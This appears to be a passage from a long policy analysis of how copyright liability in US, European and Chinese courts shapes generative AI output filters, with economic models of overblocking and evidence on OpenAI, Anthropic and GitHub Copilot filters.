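A month before these rulings, the Copyright Office published a report on training. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) summarizes its main conclusion as that training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that each case requires all four factors. The Office also concluded that the amount copied may count less heavily against a developer if output filters, which it called "guardrails", effectively limit the model's ability to output protected material from its training data. A filter that users easily evade would therefore help less. Courts don't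 have to follow the report, but Alsup and Chhabria both reasoned in a similar way.

### A clean output that did not help

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS built a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions. They took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries that Westlaw's editors write of the points of law in each case.

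ROSS's users never saw the Westlaw headnotes it had copied. The search engine returned only passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are not under copyright, so in effect ROSS had a perfect output filter. The Third Circuit, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), nevertheless held on September 29 that the copying was not fair use. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and had hoped to compete directly with it. ROSS's advertisements compared the two products, its prices were similar, and some law firms switched.

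The court noted that ROSS's product was not generative. Even so, copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling weakens the idea that clean outputs are enough, at least for a company that trains on a rival's material in order to replace the rival. A general assistant trained on millions of unrelated works is less like such a company, although a newspaper might argue that an assistant that answers questions about the news is fairly similar.

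Copyright owners also argue that the harm can be complete before a model produces anything. The Copyright Alliance (2026) contended in an October brief in the consolidated cases against OpenAI that a robust market for AI training licenses already exists. If Judge Stein counts the lost license fees as harm, OpenAI's filters can't cure it. If he rejects that theory, as Judges Alsup and Chhabria did, it will matter much more how often ChatGPT reproduces articles and how well OpenAI prevents it.

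Anthropic is relying on its lyric filters in the music publishers' case. Because the publishers dropped their secondary claims, the filters now matter mainly to Anthropic's defense of its own copying. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company told the court that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. It also argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs they complain about. On dilution, Anthropic quotes Universal Music Group telling investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign of a material problem.

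Judge Lee heard arguments on October 21 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At a hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers on which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because full lyrics, a new verse in a songwriter's style and a summary of a song pose different risks to the publishers, and a filter that stops the first may not affect the others.

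Fair use gives a developer a strong reason to prevent regurgitation, because losing the defense would affect every work in the training data, not only the few that a user extracted. If a court held that a developer had unlawfully trained on 500,000 registered books, the developer would owe $375 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per book. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle claims over the pirated copies in the library it had built. Judge Alsup had ruled that keeping those copies was not fair use, and an output filter could not have changed that ruling.

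The same reasoning favors broad filters. A plaintiff can attach a few pages of recited text to a brief, but the lawful requests that the filter refused will not appear in the case. A developer does not weaken its fair use defense by blocking the recital of public-domain poems along with protected ones.

This reason applies only to companies that train models, because a website that runs someone else's open-weight model has no training of its own to defend.

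### Munich, London and China

German law has no general fair use exception. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by fixing the lyrics in the model's parameters, which the court treated as copying, and by copying them again in ChatGPT's answers and making them available to the public.

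OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the answers. The court disagreed because the prompts were simple and did not determine the content, while OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the models. The court therefore found OpenAI directly liable and did not need a theory of secondary liability. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying in order to analyze works, did not cover memorized lyrics. The judgment was still open to appeal when the court issued it.

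An output filter can stop ChatGPT from delivering lyrics, but it leaves the copy in the model's parameters, and under this judgment that copy infringes even if nobody ever sees the words. However, GEMA proved that the lyrics were in the model by getting ChatGPT to recite them, so a filter that blocked those answers would have made memorization much harder to prove.

Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, written before the Munich judgment, proposed a more lenient rule under German tort law. Feng reasons that a provider does not actively generate the infringing text, so it should be liable only if it neglects a duty of care. That duty would usually begin when a copyright owner or a trusted third party sends a notice, though services with a higher risk of infringement might have to monitor outputs without one. The proposal resembles the *Amazon* test that California courts applied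 before *Cox*. Under the Munich court's rule, the first answer already infringes, so a provider has reason to act much earlier.

Feng also explains why a generative AI provider can't simply use the EU's safe harbor for hosting services. That rule protects companies that store information at a user's request, but a model's answer is not information the user supplied.

Chinese courts have held AI providers liable on two different grounds in cases over Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In one case, a Shanghai company with the Chinese rights to the character sued the operator of a website that generated recognizable pictures of him on request. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the operator had itself infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. The operator had used another company's model and had not trained one, so the court refused to order it to delete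 training data. The court did order it to add keyword filters or similar measures until ordinary prompts no longer produced Ultraman. The court also awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, and the judgment took effect.

The size of the award suggests the order mattered more than the money. The order also set a usable standard, since it required the website to stop normal requests but not every determined user.

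The second case concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small add-on models to reproduce him, and published those models for others to use. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the platform as a helper, not the direct infringer, because the users had supplied the pictures and published the models. The court still held the platform liable because Ultraman was famous, the platform earned money from the service, and it should have noticed the infringement and taken reasonable measures. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in December 2024. Under *Cox*, the same facts would probably not support a contributory claim.

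Blocking had its clearest effect on a lawsuit in London, where Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of Stable Diffusion and some of the pictures it produced. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its main copyright claim about outputs. By then Stability had blocked the prompts Getty complained of, which gave Getty most of what a court order would have.

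On November 4, 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, that Stability had imported an infringing article into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article", but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs. That holding is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgment a week later, although the German court had specific lyrics to compare with specific answers. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal.

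Getty won a small part of its trademark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that the user was responsible for the output, but the judge placed responsibility on the company that controlled the training. The user had not asked for the watermark and could not easily have avoided it.

### What European law asks of model developers

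In 2025, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about responsibility for chatbot answers. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, had sued Google because Google's Gemini chatbot summarized an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court paused the case without deciding whether Google was liable. Its questions include whether training a chatbot counts as copying and whether the provider is the one who copies when a user's prompt refers to the article. The Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law binds national courts in all 27 member states, so its answer could confirm or undercut the Munich court's view that the provider is responsible.

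EU regulation also encourages filtering before any infringement occurs. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material in an infringing way, and to forbidding infringing uses in their terms. Both commitments apply whether the developer runs its own chatbot or supplies the model to another company.

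That last point conflicts with Feng's proposal to exempt developers from output filters if they only supply businesses or release open-weight models. The argument for the exemption is that the company running the final service sees the prompts and can judge the risk. The argument for the Code's approach is that only the developer can change the training, and thousands of small services would otherwise each have to build a filter.

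Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that its copyright policy is adequate. The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine model developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

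The commitment is moderate. "Proportionate" safeguards need not stop everything, and the text concerns infringing reproduction, not every mention of a character. It can be enforced without a copyright owner suing. For a large developer, it is probably a weaker reason to block Elsa than the Munich and Guangzhou judgments are, but a good reason to have some filter and document it.

The effect of these foreign rules on American users depends on where the filter sits. A provider can apply a word list in Germany without applying it in Ohio, but it can't easily do the same with a refusal trained into the model's weights unless it maintains separate versions. A developer that trains one model for the world will therefore tend to give American users the same refusals it trained in to satisfy European and Chinese rules.

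### Trademarks and sexual images of children

US trademark law still has the kind of rule that *Cox* removed from copyright. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), generic drug makers sold capsules in the same colors as Ives's brand, and some pharmacists passed them off as the brand-name drug. The Supreme Court said a manufacturer is responsible if it intentionally induces trademark infringement, or if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

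Lower courts have extended this rule to some services. In 2010, however, the Second Circuit held that eBay was not liable for counterfeit Tiffany jewelry merely because it knew generally that some sellers offered fakes. A trademark owner had to show that the service knew of particular infringing listings, and eBay removed the listings Tiffany reported.

Suppose Disney tells an image service that a named account is making Elsa pictures for unlicensed T-shirts. If the service keeps supplying that account, Disney might have a contributory trademark claim under *Inwood*, although its contributory copyright claim would fail. The service could respond by closing that account without stopping everyone else from drawing Elsa, because a picture kept at home does not confuse any buyer about who made it. *Inwood* therefore gives the service a good reason to respond to specific notices but little reason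 to adopt a general output filter.

Criminal law provides a much stronger reason to filter, though for different content. US federal law forbids knowingly producing, distributing or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. Neither a license nor fair use is a defense.

When a user generates child sexual abuse material with a model, the provider's staff could face criminal charges as well as the user. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this question under German law, with two public prosecutors taking part. Germany does not hold companies criminally liable, so the risk falls on individuals, such as a developer or a company's legal representative. A user who deliberately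 requests such an image is normally the main offender. Someone responsible for the model can be liable for assisting if they acted intentionally, which includes knowing that the crime might happen and accepting that risk.

Several facts may bear on that intent, including the model's purpose, its terms of use and whether its content moderation meets the state of the art. A serious filter is evidence that the people behind the model did not accept the crime. Filters play a similar role against a charge of inducement in copyright, but here losing can mean prison, so providers have little reason to experiment with looser settings. Such a filter can also refuse innocent pictures of children, and providers will probably tolerate many of those refusals.

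### Which filters would remain without contributory liability

If US contributory liability disappeared, filters against sexual images of children would not change, since they never depended on copyright. Filters that stop models from reciting books and lyrics would almost certainly remain. Developers need them to defend training in American courts, they risk direct liability in Germany without them, and those that signed the EU's Code have promised to have them.

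Filters for characters such as Elsa have weaker legal support. Fair use gives developers some reason to keep them, because a picture of Elsa may also reproduce protected material from the training data. However, courts have so far applied this argument mainly to text. The Guangzhou judgment supports character filters directly, but only for services in China. In the United States, the main legal reason for these filters would be that the provider itself might be liable as the maker of the picture. It might also be vicariously liable.

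An American website that runs another developer's model, charges a flat fee and serves only American users would have the least remaining reason to filter. It would not have to defend the model's training or worry about foreign judgments. If a court also treated the site's users as the makers of their pictures, copyright law would give the site little reason to refuse a request for Elsa.

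## Economic models of when liability causes overblocking

Even a small legal risk can make a provider refuse a request if refusing costs it less than the expected liability. Legal scholars and economists studied this problem in accountants, booksellers and web hosts long before generative AI providers faced it.

### Why the law recruits gatekeepers

Courts usually hold the wrongdoer liable, but sometimes they also hold someone who could have prevented the wrong responsible. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) coined the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. His examples of third-party liability include lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. An image service that could refuse to draw infringing pictures is in a similar position.

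Copyright owners have practical reasons to prefer suing gatekeepers, since infringing users are hard to identify and many are teenagers or students who couldn't pay damages. In 2003, the economist William Landes and the law professor Douglas Lichtman set out when indirect liability for copyright infringement makes economic sense. The case is stronger if infringement does a lot of harm, if the product's lawful uses are worth little, and if suing the company saves much of the cost of suing users. It is also stronger if the company can cheaply change the product to reduce infringement without disturbing lawful uses. The last condition is the hardest for a generator to meet, because filtering by word list is cheap but also blocks lawful requests.

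The standard economic advice is to make whoever causes harm pay for all of it. A factory that pays for its pollution will install a cleaner only if the cleaner costs less than the damage, so a court only has to measure the harm. This advice assumes that the factory also receives the benefit of what it produces. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) shows what happens when a company pays for the harm but somebody else gets most of the benefit.

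### Hamdani's two filters

Hamdani imagines a website of photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner and has a 10 percent chance of infringing copyright. An infringing photograph does 1,000 of harm, and damages are set at exactly that amount. Two filters are available, and each costs 20 per photograph. Filter A removes half of the infringing photographs and no lawful ones. Filter B removes 60 percent of the infringing photographs but also 10 percent of the lawful ones.

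| Choice | Net value per photograph if the owner runs the site on her own computer | Cost per photograph to a hosting company that charges a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A | 120 | 70 |
| Filter B | 110 | 60 |

With filter A, the owner starts with 200, pays 20 for the filter, loses photographs worth 10 and expects to pay 50 in damages, which leaves 120. She chooses A, as would anyone who counted all the costs and benefits. The hosting company pays only for the filter and the damages, so it chooses B. It ignores the lawful photographs that B removes because its fee is the same without them.

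The host and the owner could in principle bargain their way out of this. Moving from B to A is worth 20 to the owner and costs the host only 10, so she could pay it 15 to switch and both would gain. Hamdani gives several reasons why such bargains fail, and they apply with more force to a generator:

- Negotiating over a single item costs more than the item is worth. A web host at least has one customer and one photograph to discuss. Nobody will call Google's lawyers about a picture worth a few cents.
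- Customers can't easily see what a company filters. Microsoft's Hotmail service once blocked some outgoing mail for months before users learned that this was deliberate.
- A promise to filter lightly can hurt a company in court. In *Netcom*, the copyright owners cited the company's reputation for refusing to police its users. The court did not accept this as proof of a financial benefit, but after *Cox* an owner could offer the same kind of promise as evidence of inducement.

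Competition limits overblocking somewhat, since users can leave a service that refuses too much. But users also choose services for quality and price, and the best image model may have the strictest filter. A service known for lax filtering would attract more infringers, raising its legal costs and therefore its prices.

Hamdani accepts that even a good filter will remove some lawful material. Suppose a photograph is 70 percent likely to infringe, would do 100 of harm if it did, and is worth 50. If finding out for certain would cost 150, the sensible choice is to take it down, even though it may be lawful. Some overblocking is therefore reasonable when information is imperfect. The problem is the additional overblocking that results from ignoring what users lose.

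### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars call the same problem collateral censorship when it concerns speech. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu 2011) describes it as an intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. In 1959, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would otherwise sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too.

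Authors also censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit, so Wu asks why an intermediary would suppress more than the author would. One reason is that authors get benefits from their speech that an intermediary doesn't, such as a reputation, revenge on a bad merchant or the satisfaction of having said something. An intermediary may earn advertising revenue, but losing one post hardly changes it. The intermediary also faces more legal risk because it has to judge a large volume of material quickly, without the author's knowledge of the facts.

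Wu concludes that immunity makes sense for companies with an intermediary's incentives but not for those with an original speaker's. He criticizes courts for asking who "made up" the content instead of who is speaking. Generators are hard to classify under this theory. The model composes the picture, which makes the provider look like a speaker, and the Munich court treated OpenAI much that way. But the user is the one who wants a particular picture of Elsa, and the provider has no more stake in it than a message board has in a particular post.

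In Hamdani's model, the host overblocks because it bears the harm while someone else gets the benefit, and it makes no difference whether the claim is for secondary or direct liability. A provider directly liable for every infringing picture would have the same reason to refuse lawful ones. *Cox* removed one source of the pressure to overblock, but it didn't change who benefits from the output.

### Smaller penalties and other remedies

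Hamdani shows that reducing damages does not prevent overblocking by a company that charges a fixed fee. Removing one more photograph costs the company nothing, so it will remove any doubtful one to avoid even a small penalty, until customers start to leave.

The result changes if the host shares in the site's revenue. Suppose it receives 10 percent. Filter B then costs it 2 more in lost fees than filter A, so it prefers A if the penalty is below 200. Hamdani concludes that a penalty of no more than 200 would lead the host to choose the accurate filter, but his calculation leaves out the option of not filtering. With a penalty of 200 and no filter, the host would collect 20 in fees and expect to pay 20 in penalties, so it would break even. With filter A it would lose 11, so it would choose not to filter. No penalty makes this host choose A, because it pays the whole cost of the filter and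 receives only a tenth of the revenue. If the filter cost 2 instead of 20, a penalty between 60 and 200 would work.

Running an image classifier costs little, so a provider that sells credits might be in this better position. It loses 4 cents whenever it refuses a lawful 4-cent picture, whereas a provider with flat subscriptions loses nothing directly. But charging by the picture also makes a vicarious liability claim easier to bring, a problem Hamdani noted for hosts. Copyright law thus discourages a pricing method that would give providers a direct financial reason to fulfill lawful requests.

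His other main remedy is for courts or regulators to decide how much filtering is enough. A company that meets the standard owes nothing for the infringement it misses, so it has no reason to filter further. This remedy requires the same difficult estimates as the product-liability test that Menell and Nimmer proposed. Uncertainty about the standard also brings back some of the overblocking, because a company that doesn't know how much filtering a court will require will filter more than necessary to be safe.

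A rule that holds companies liable only for violations they know about avoids much of the overblocking because it gives them no reason to look for doubtful material. But it also rewards them for not looking, as the lawsuit over Anthropic's lyric filters illustrated, so Hamdani wanted to combine it with a duty to monitor.

### The case for more liability

Other economic work puts more weight on what happens when platforms face too little liability. Spier and Van Loo (2025) distinguish a platform's incentives to protect its participants, who can leave if it treats them badly, from its incentives to protect bystanders, who can't make that threat. Disney is largely a bystander when someone uses an image service to generate a picture of Elsa, and the service loses no revenue by ignoring Disney's complaints. They argue that economics doesn't justify a broad liability shield for platforms, and that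 in many settings it supports greater liability.

*Efficient Copyright Filters for Online Hosting Platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which a platform develops a filter that sometimes blocks lawful uploads. The copyright owner then searches the uploads that got through, also imperfectly, and can send a takedown notice. In the efficient arrangement, the owner has a reason to consider fair use before sending a notice, and the platform can no longer avoid liability just by removing material promptly after receiving one.

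The second result differs from Hamdani's because the two models start from different liability rules. Hamdani's host already pays for every infringement, so it filters too much. A platform that can avoid liability by answering notices has little legal reason to develop a filter, and some liability would give it a reason. The first result concerns overblocking caused by owners who complain about lawful material, which Hamdani's example leaves out. Such complaints may matter more for generators than for hosts, because a generator has to act on a complaint by blocking future requests.

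Few formal models deal with generative AI and copyright, and most of those concern training. Liang and Lu review two early ones. Joshua Gans (2024) finds that copyright protection helps when a developer trains a small model on works whose owners it can identify and pay. The effect is unclear for models trained on much of the web, where advance licensing isn't feasible. For these, he considers a rule that permits training but lets harmed owners seek compensation afterwards. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang (2025) find that generous fair use can be beneficial when training data is abundant but can be harmful when new human work is scarce. Neither result shows when a provider will refuse lawful requests.

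Liang and Lu's own proposal would change which requests are lawful. An output would infringe a work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Suppose a model can produce anything that lies between two works it trained on, and it trained on four works, located at 0, 4, 6 and 10 on a line. The model can produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the first work it could produce only 4 to 10, and without the last only 0 to 6. The permissible outputs are those between 4 and 6, which don't depend on any single work. As the training data grows, this restriction fades away if very unusual works are extremely rare, but it can persist if they are more common.

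Such a rule could cover imitations of a distinctive style, which copyright does not now protect. It would probably make providers more cautious, because a filter can compare a picture with Elsa but can't determine from the picture alone whether the model could have made it without training on a particular work.

Cohen instead proposes a rule that would make the provider pay when a copied work appears too often in the training data. This gives the provider a reason to remove duplicates, which makes a model less likely to reproduce a work by accident, and it needn't lead to any refusals. The rule would help less with famous characters. Pictures of Elsa are all over the web, so removing enough of them would be hard, and blocking her name might still cost less.

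### A model of blocking one character

The following model is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A service receives *n* requests for one character, and a share *p* of them would produce infringing pictures. The service can deliver all the pictures or block the character altogether. Four amounts of money and one probability affect the decision:

- The service earns *b* = $0.01 for each picture it delivers.
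- If it delivers the pictures, it faces a chance *q* of having to pay damages *D* = $30,000 for the character, the ordinary maximum for one work.
- Each infringing picture does *H* = $0.50 of harm to the owner.
- Each lawful picture is worth *V* = $0.20 to the user.

The service blocks the character if its expected damages exceed its revenue (*qD* > *nb*). Society gains from the block only if the harm avoided exceeds the value of the lawful uses lost (*npH* > *n*(1 − *p*)*V*).

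Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for pictures of a character, 20 percent of which infringe, and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying damages. Its expected damages are $30 and its revenue is $10, so it blocks the character. The block prevents $100 of harm from 200 infringing pictures, but users lose 800 lawful pictures worth $160, which leaves society $60 worse off.

The service makes the wrong choice because it earns 1 cent from a picture that is worth 20 cents to the user, which is Hamdani's argument with different numbers. High damages are only part of the reason. The service expects to pay $30, less than the $100 of harm the pictures do, and it would have even more reason to block if it had to pay the full $100.

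If a ruling such as *Cox* made liability ten times less likely, expected damages would fall to $3 and the service would deliver the pictures. That would be the right result for this character but the wrong one for a character whose requests mostly infringe.

| | 20 percent of requests infringe | 60 percent of requests infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided and lawful value lost by blocking | $100 and $160, so society should not block | $300 and $80, so society should block |
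| Chance of damages 1 in 1,000 ($30 against $10) | Service blocks, which is overblocking | Service blocks, correctly |
| Chance of damages 1 in 10,000 ($3 against $10) | Service delivers, correctly | Service delivers, which is underblocking |

At these values, society gains from a block if more than about 29 percent of the requests infringe. But the service's own calculation doesn't include that share, so the service treats both characters alike. Narrower liability corrects its mistake about the first character but creates one about the second. A better rule would have to make the service's expected cost depend on how many of the pictures infringe, or on how carefully it tries to identify the ones that do.

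### Why damages per work favor blocking the name

Most providers can block some requests and deliver the rest. Suppose the service in the first example could use a filter that stops 90 percent of the infringing requests and 10 percent of the lawful ones. It would deliver 20 infringing pictures and 720 lawful ones, and earn $7.40. The filter would avoid $90 of harm and cost users $16 in lawful pictures, so society would gain $74. Blocking the name would leave society $60 worse off.

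Whether the service uses this filter depends on how the owner enforces its rights. If the owner discovers infringement by chance, a tenth as many infringing pictures might mean roughly a tenth of the risk, so expected damages would fall to $3 and the service would keep $4.40 by using the filter. But if the owner has lawyers who test the service until something gets through, 20 infringing pictures are nearly as dangerous as 200. The risk would stay near $30, and the service would do better to block the name. Film studios have the money to search this way, but few individual illustrators do.

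Counting damages per work can also produce the opposite result. If each picture brings in 1 cent, a service that sells more than 3 million pictures of a character would earn more than the single $30,000 award, even if it were certain to lose in court. An award for willful infringement could be five times as large, which would raise the threshold to 15 million pictures. For a very popular character, a service might therefore accept the damages as a cost of business, unless a court also ordered it to stop.

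### What the model leaves out

Lost customers could easily reverse the result. In the first example, the service gains $20 by blocking, but if two people cancel a $20 monthly subscription because of the refusal, it loses $40 in the first month alone. Few people would probably cancel over one character, but more will if the service refuses many.

Concern for its reputation may lead a company to block more or to block less. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) begins with the reasons a platform has to stop misconduct even when it faces no liability. A company may block a character to avoid bad publicity, and it may stop blocking for the same reason. Hamdani reports that in 2000 about a third of 50 universities surveyed had blocked Napster. After the press took an interest, universities refused the music industry's requests to block it, citing academic freedom.

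Licensing deals give providers another motive to overblock. A provider that hopes to license a studio's characters may block them during negotiations, even if it expects to win any lawsuit, because the studio's goodwill is worth more than the revenue from generating images of them. If the studio then licenses one service exclusively, rival services may face a higher risk of being sued, since the studio has a paying partner to protect.

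The model also assumes that an infringing picture has no value to the user who requests it. If users value those pictures at 20 cents too, blocking each one saves society 30 cents instead of 50. Blocking then looks worse in the first example, because it prevents $60 of net harm and still costs $160, but it remains worthwhile when 60 percent of requests infringe.

Finally, a user who is refused a picture of Elsa may try another service, run an open-weight model at home or draw her in a paint program. If half of the users succeed this way with no extra trouble, the block prevents only half of the harm and destroys only half of the lawful value. Whether blocking benefits society doesn't change, but the net gain or loss is halved. The service's own calculation stays the same, because it avoids the risk of damages wherever its users go.

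## What deployed systems block, and when that changed

Providers rarely publish the names they block or the dates they changed their filters. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, company statements, contract terms and reporters' own tests. The fullest record concerns ChatGPT, because news publishers have spent more than two years demanding OpenAI's files in court.

### OpenAI's filter for recited text

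The most detailed account is a July 2026 motion by OpenAI's opponents, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis. It asks the court to sanction OpenAI for hiding evidence. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) described the motion as an escalation of the case. The motion's claims are allegations, and the public copy has many redactions, but it relies partly on sworn testimony from OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco.

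According to the motion, OpenAI began working on the problem in May 2022, six months before it released ChatGPT, and its solution was a filter. The company called the work Project Giraffe and describes it as a way to limit inadvertent regurgitation, according to a Daily News report quoted by Currier (2026), a copyright blogger. Staff searched the training data for the publishers' articles and kept those that a model was likely to reproduce. They also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023, removed personal information and ran tests. One round of tests took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to OpenAI to complain about its use of Times articles.

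In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT feature. In January 2024, after the Times had sued, OpenAI said it had acted as soon as it learned that the feature could reproduce live content in unintended ways. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero".

OpenAI has not announced when the filter went live, but court filings suggest it was probably between early 2023 and June 2024. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversation logs from before it had the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the logs as sets of 78 million and 10 million. The larger set was complete by June 2023. The Center for Investigative Reporting sued a year later, and *OpenAI's Unauthorized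 Regurgitation of Copyright-Protected Works of Journalism* (legalpdf, 2024) summarizes its complaint as mentioning "recent adjustments" that reduced regurgitation.

The Times's letter and its lawsuit both fall in that period. So do OpenAI's first partnerships with news organizations, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* dates from 2023. A publisher that licenses its articles to OpenAI has less to sell if ChatGPT recites everyone's articles for free. But the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI added blocks and filters to keep them from gathering evidence, as Whitford (2026) reported in *OpenAI tried to thwart evidence collection in US suits, per unsealed claims*. The timing can't settle which motive is right, since a filter that stops a reader from getting an article also stops the publisher's lawyer. It does show that the lawsuit was not the original cause, because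 OpenAI started Project Giraffe 19 months before the Times sued.

The 88 million logs matter because later logs alone can't show how much the filter does. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI said the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. A good filter would produce a low rate, but so would users having little interest in getting old news recited. The earlier logs can help separate these explanations because no filter had acted on them.

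Even at a rate of one in 830,000, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions. The publishers say that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of conversations for storage.

The publishers also dispute the sample. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had chosen, partly because it had deleted the originals. They argue that the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online, which is where copying of recent news is most likely. OpenAI's first version had 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer.

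### Lyrics and computer code

Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers in their lawsuit lets it change its lyric filters only if the changes do not make them materially less effective. *Cox* did not release Anthropic from that promise, so the filters can't serve as a test of how companies responded to the decision.

Anthropic also limits quotation without a separate filter, using the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a provider gives a model before the user's message. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted in 2025 that the prompt for Claude's search tool includes a firm instruction to repeat no more than a short sentence from any page the model retrieves. The limit applies to public-domain government reports as well as newspaper articles, so it blocks some lawful quotation. Anthropic can rewrite the instruction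 quickly, whereas changing a trained refusal requires more training.

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, has a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, though customers can turn it off. Soon after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021, programmers got it to recite a famous routine from the video game Quake III, including the original comments. GitHub's own study that year found that about 0.1 percent of suggestions contained code copied verbatim from the training data. GitHub offered the filter when it began selling Copilot to the public in June 2022. The filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and withholds the suggestion if there is a match. Programmers sued GitHub five months later, in November 2022.

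Users or their employers can choose to allow or block matching code. The filter doesn't look at licenses, so it also blocks code that anyone may copy. Blocking would be a poor default for many programmers, since open-source licenses usually permit copying if the programmer keeps a notice or meets other conditions. For users who allow matches, GitHub has since added a feature that shows where the code appears and which license covers it. This suits code better than refusal because it gives users the information they need to copy lawfully.

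### Filters as a condition of contract

A business that turns off Copilot's filter can lose its indemnity. In September 2023, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, promised to defend commercial customers sued by copyright owners over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment. This indemnity applies only if the customer used the built-in guardrails and content filters. For GitHub Copilot, that meant setting the public-code filter to block.

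Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn. OpenAI's promise excludes customers who disabled or ignored its filtering or citation features, or who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe. Google's also excludes customers who don't use the filters it supplies.

These terms make filtering attractive to customers who would otherwise resent it. When a programmer copies protected code, Microsoft pays the software company's lawyers only if the company left the filter on. A cautious legal department will therefore turn the filter on for everyone, even though programmers lose some harmless suggestions.

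Even after *Cox*, indemnities also give providers a reason to filter. An advertising agency that publishes an infringing picture is a direct infringer, so the copyright owner can still sue it. If the provider has promised to cover the agency, the provider pays, even though it would not be liable as a contributory infringer. For a provider with many business customers, these contracts restore much of the risk that the Supreme Court removed.

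The condition that customers should have known about an infringement is awkward, because users often have no reliable way of knowing. Cohen suggests dividing fault between user and provider by considering what the user would have done with a model whose training data left out the copied work and everything derived from it. The user is to blame if they would probably have copied the work anyway, for instance by pasting it into the prompt, but deserves protection if they would almost certainly not have copied it. This is fairer than asking whether a filter was on, but much harder to prove.

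Consumers usually get no indemnity, so these contracts explain the settings of business products better than they explain Gemini's refusal to draw Elsa for a consumer.

### Characters and the studios

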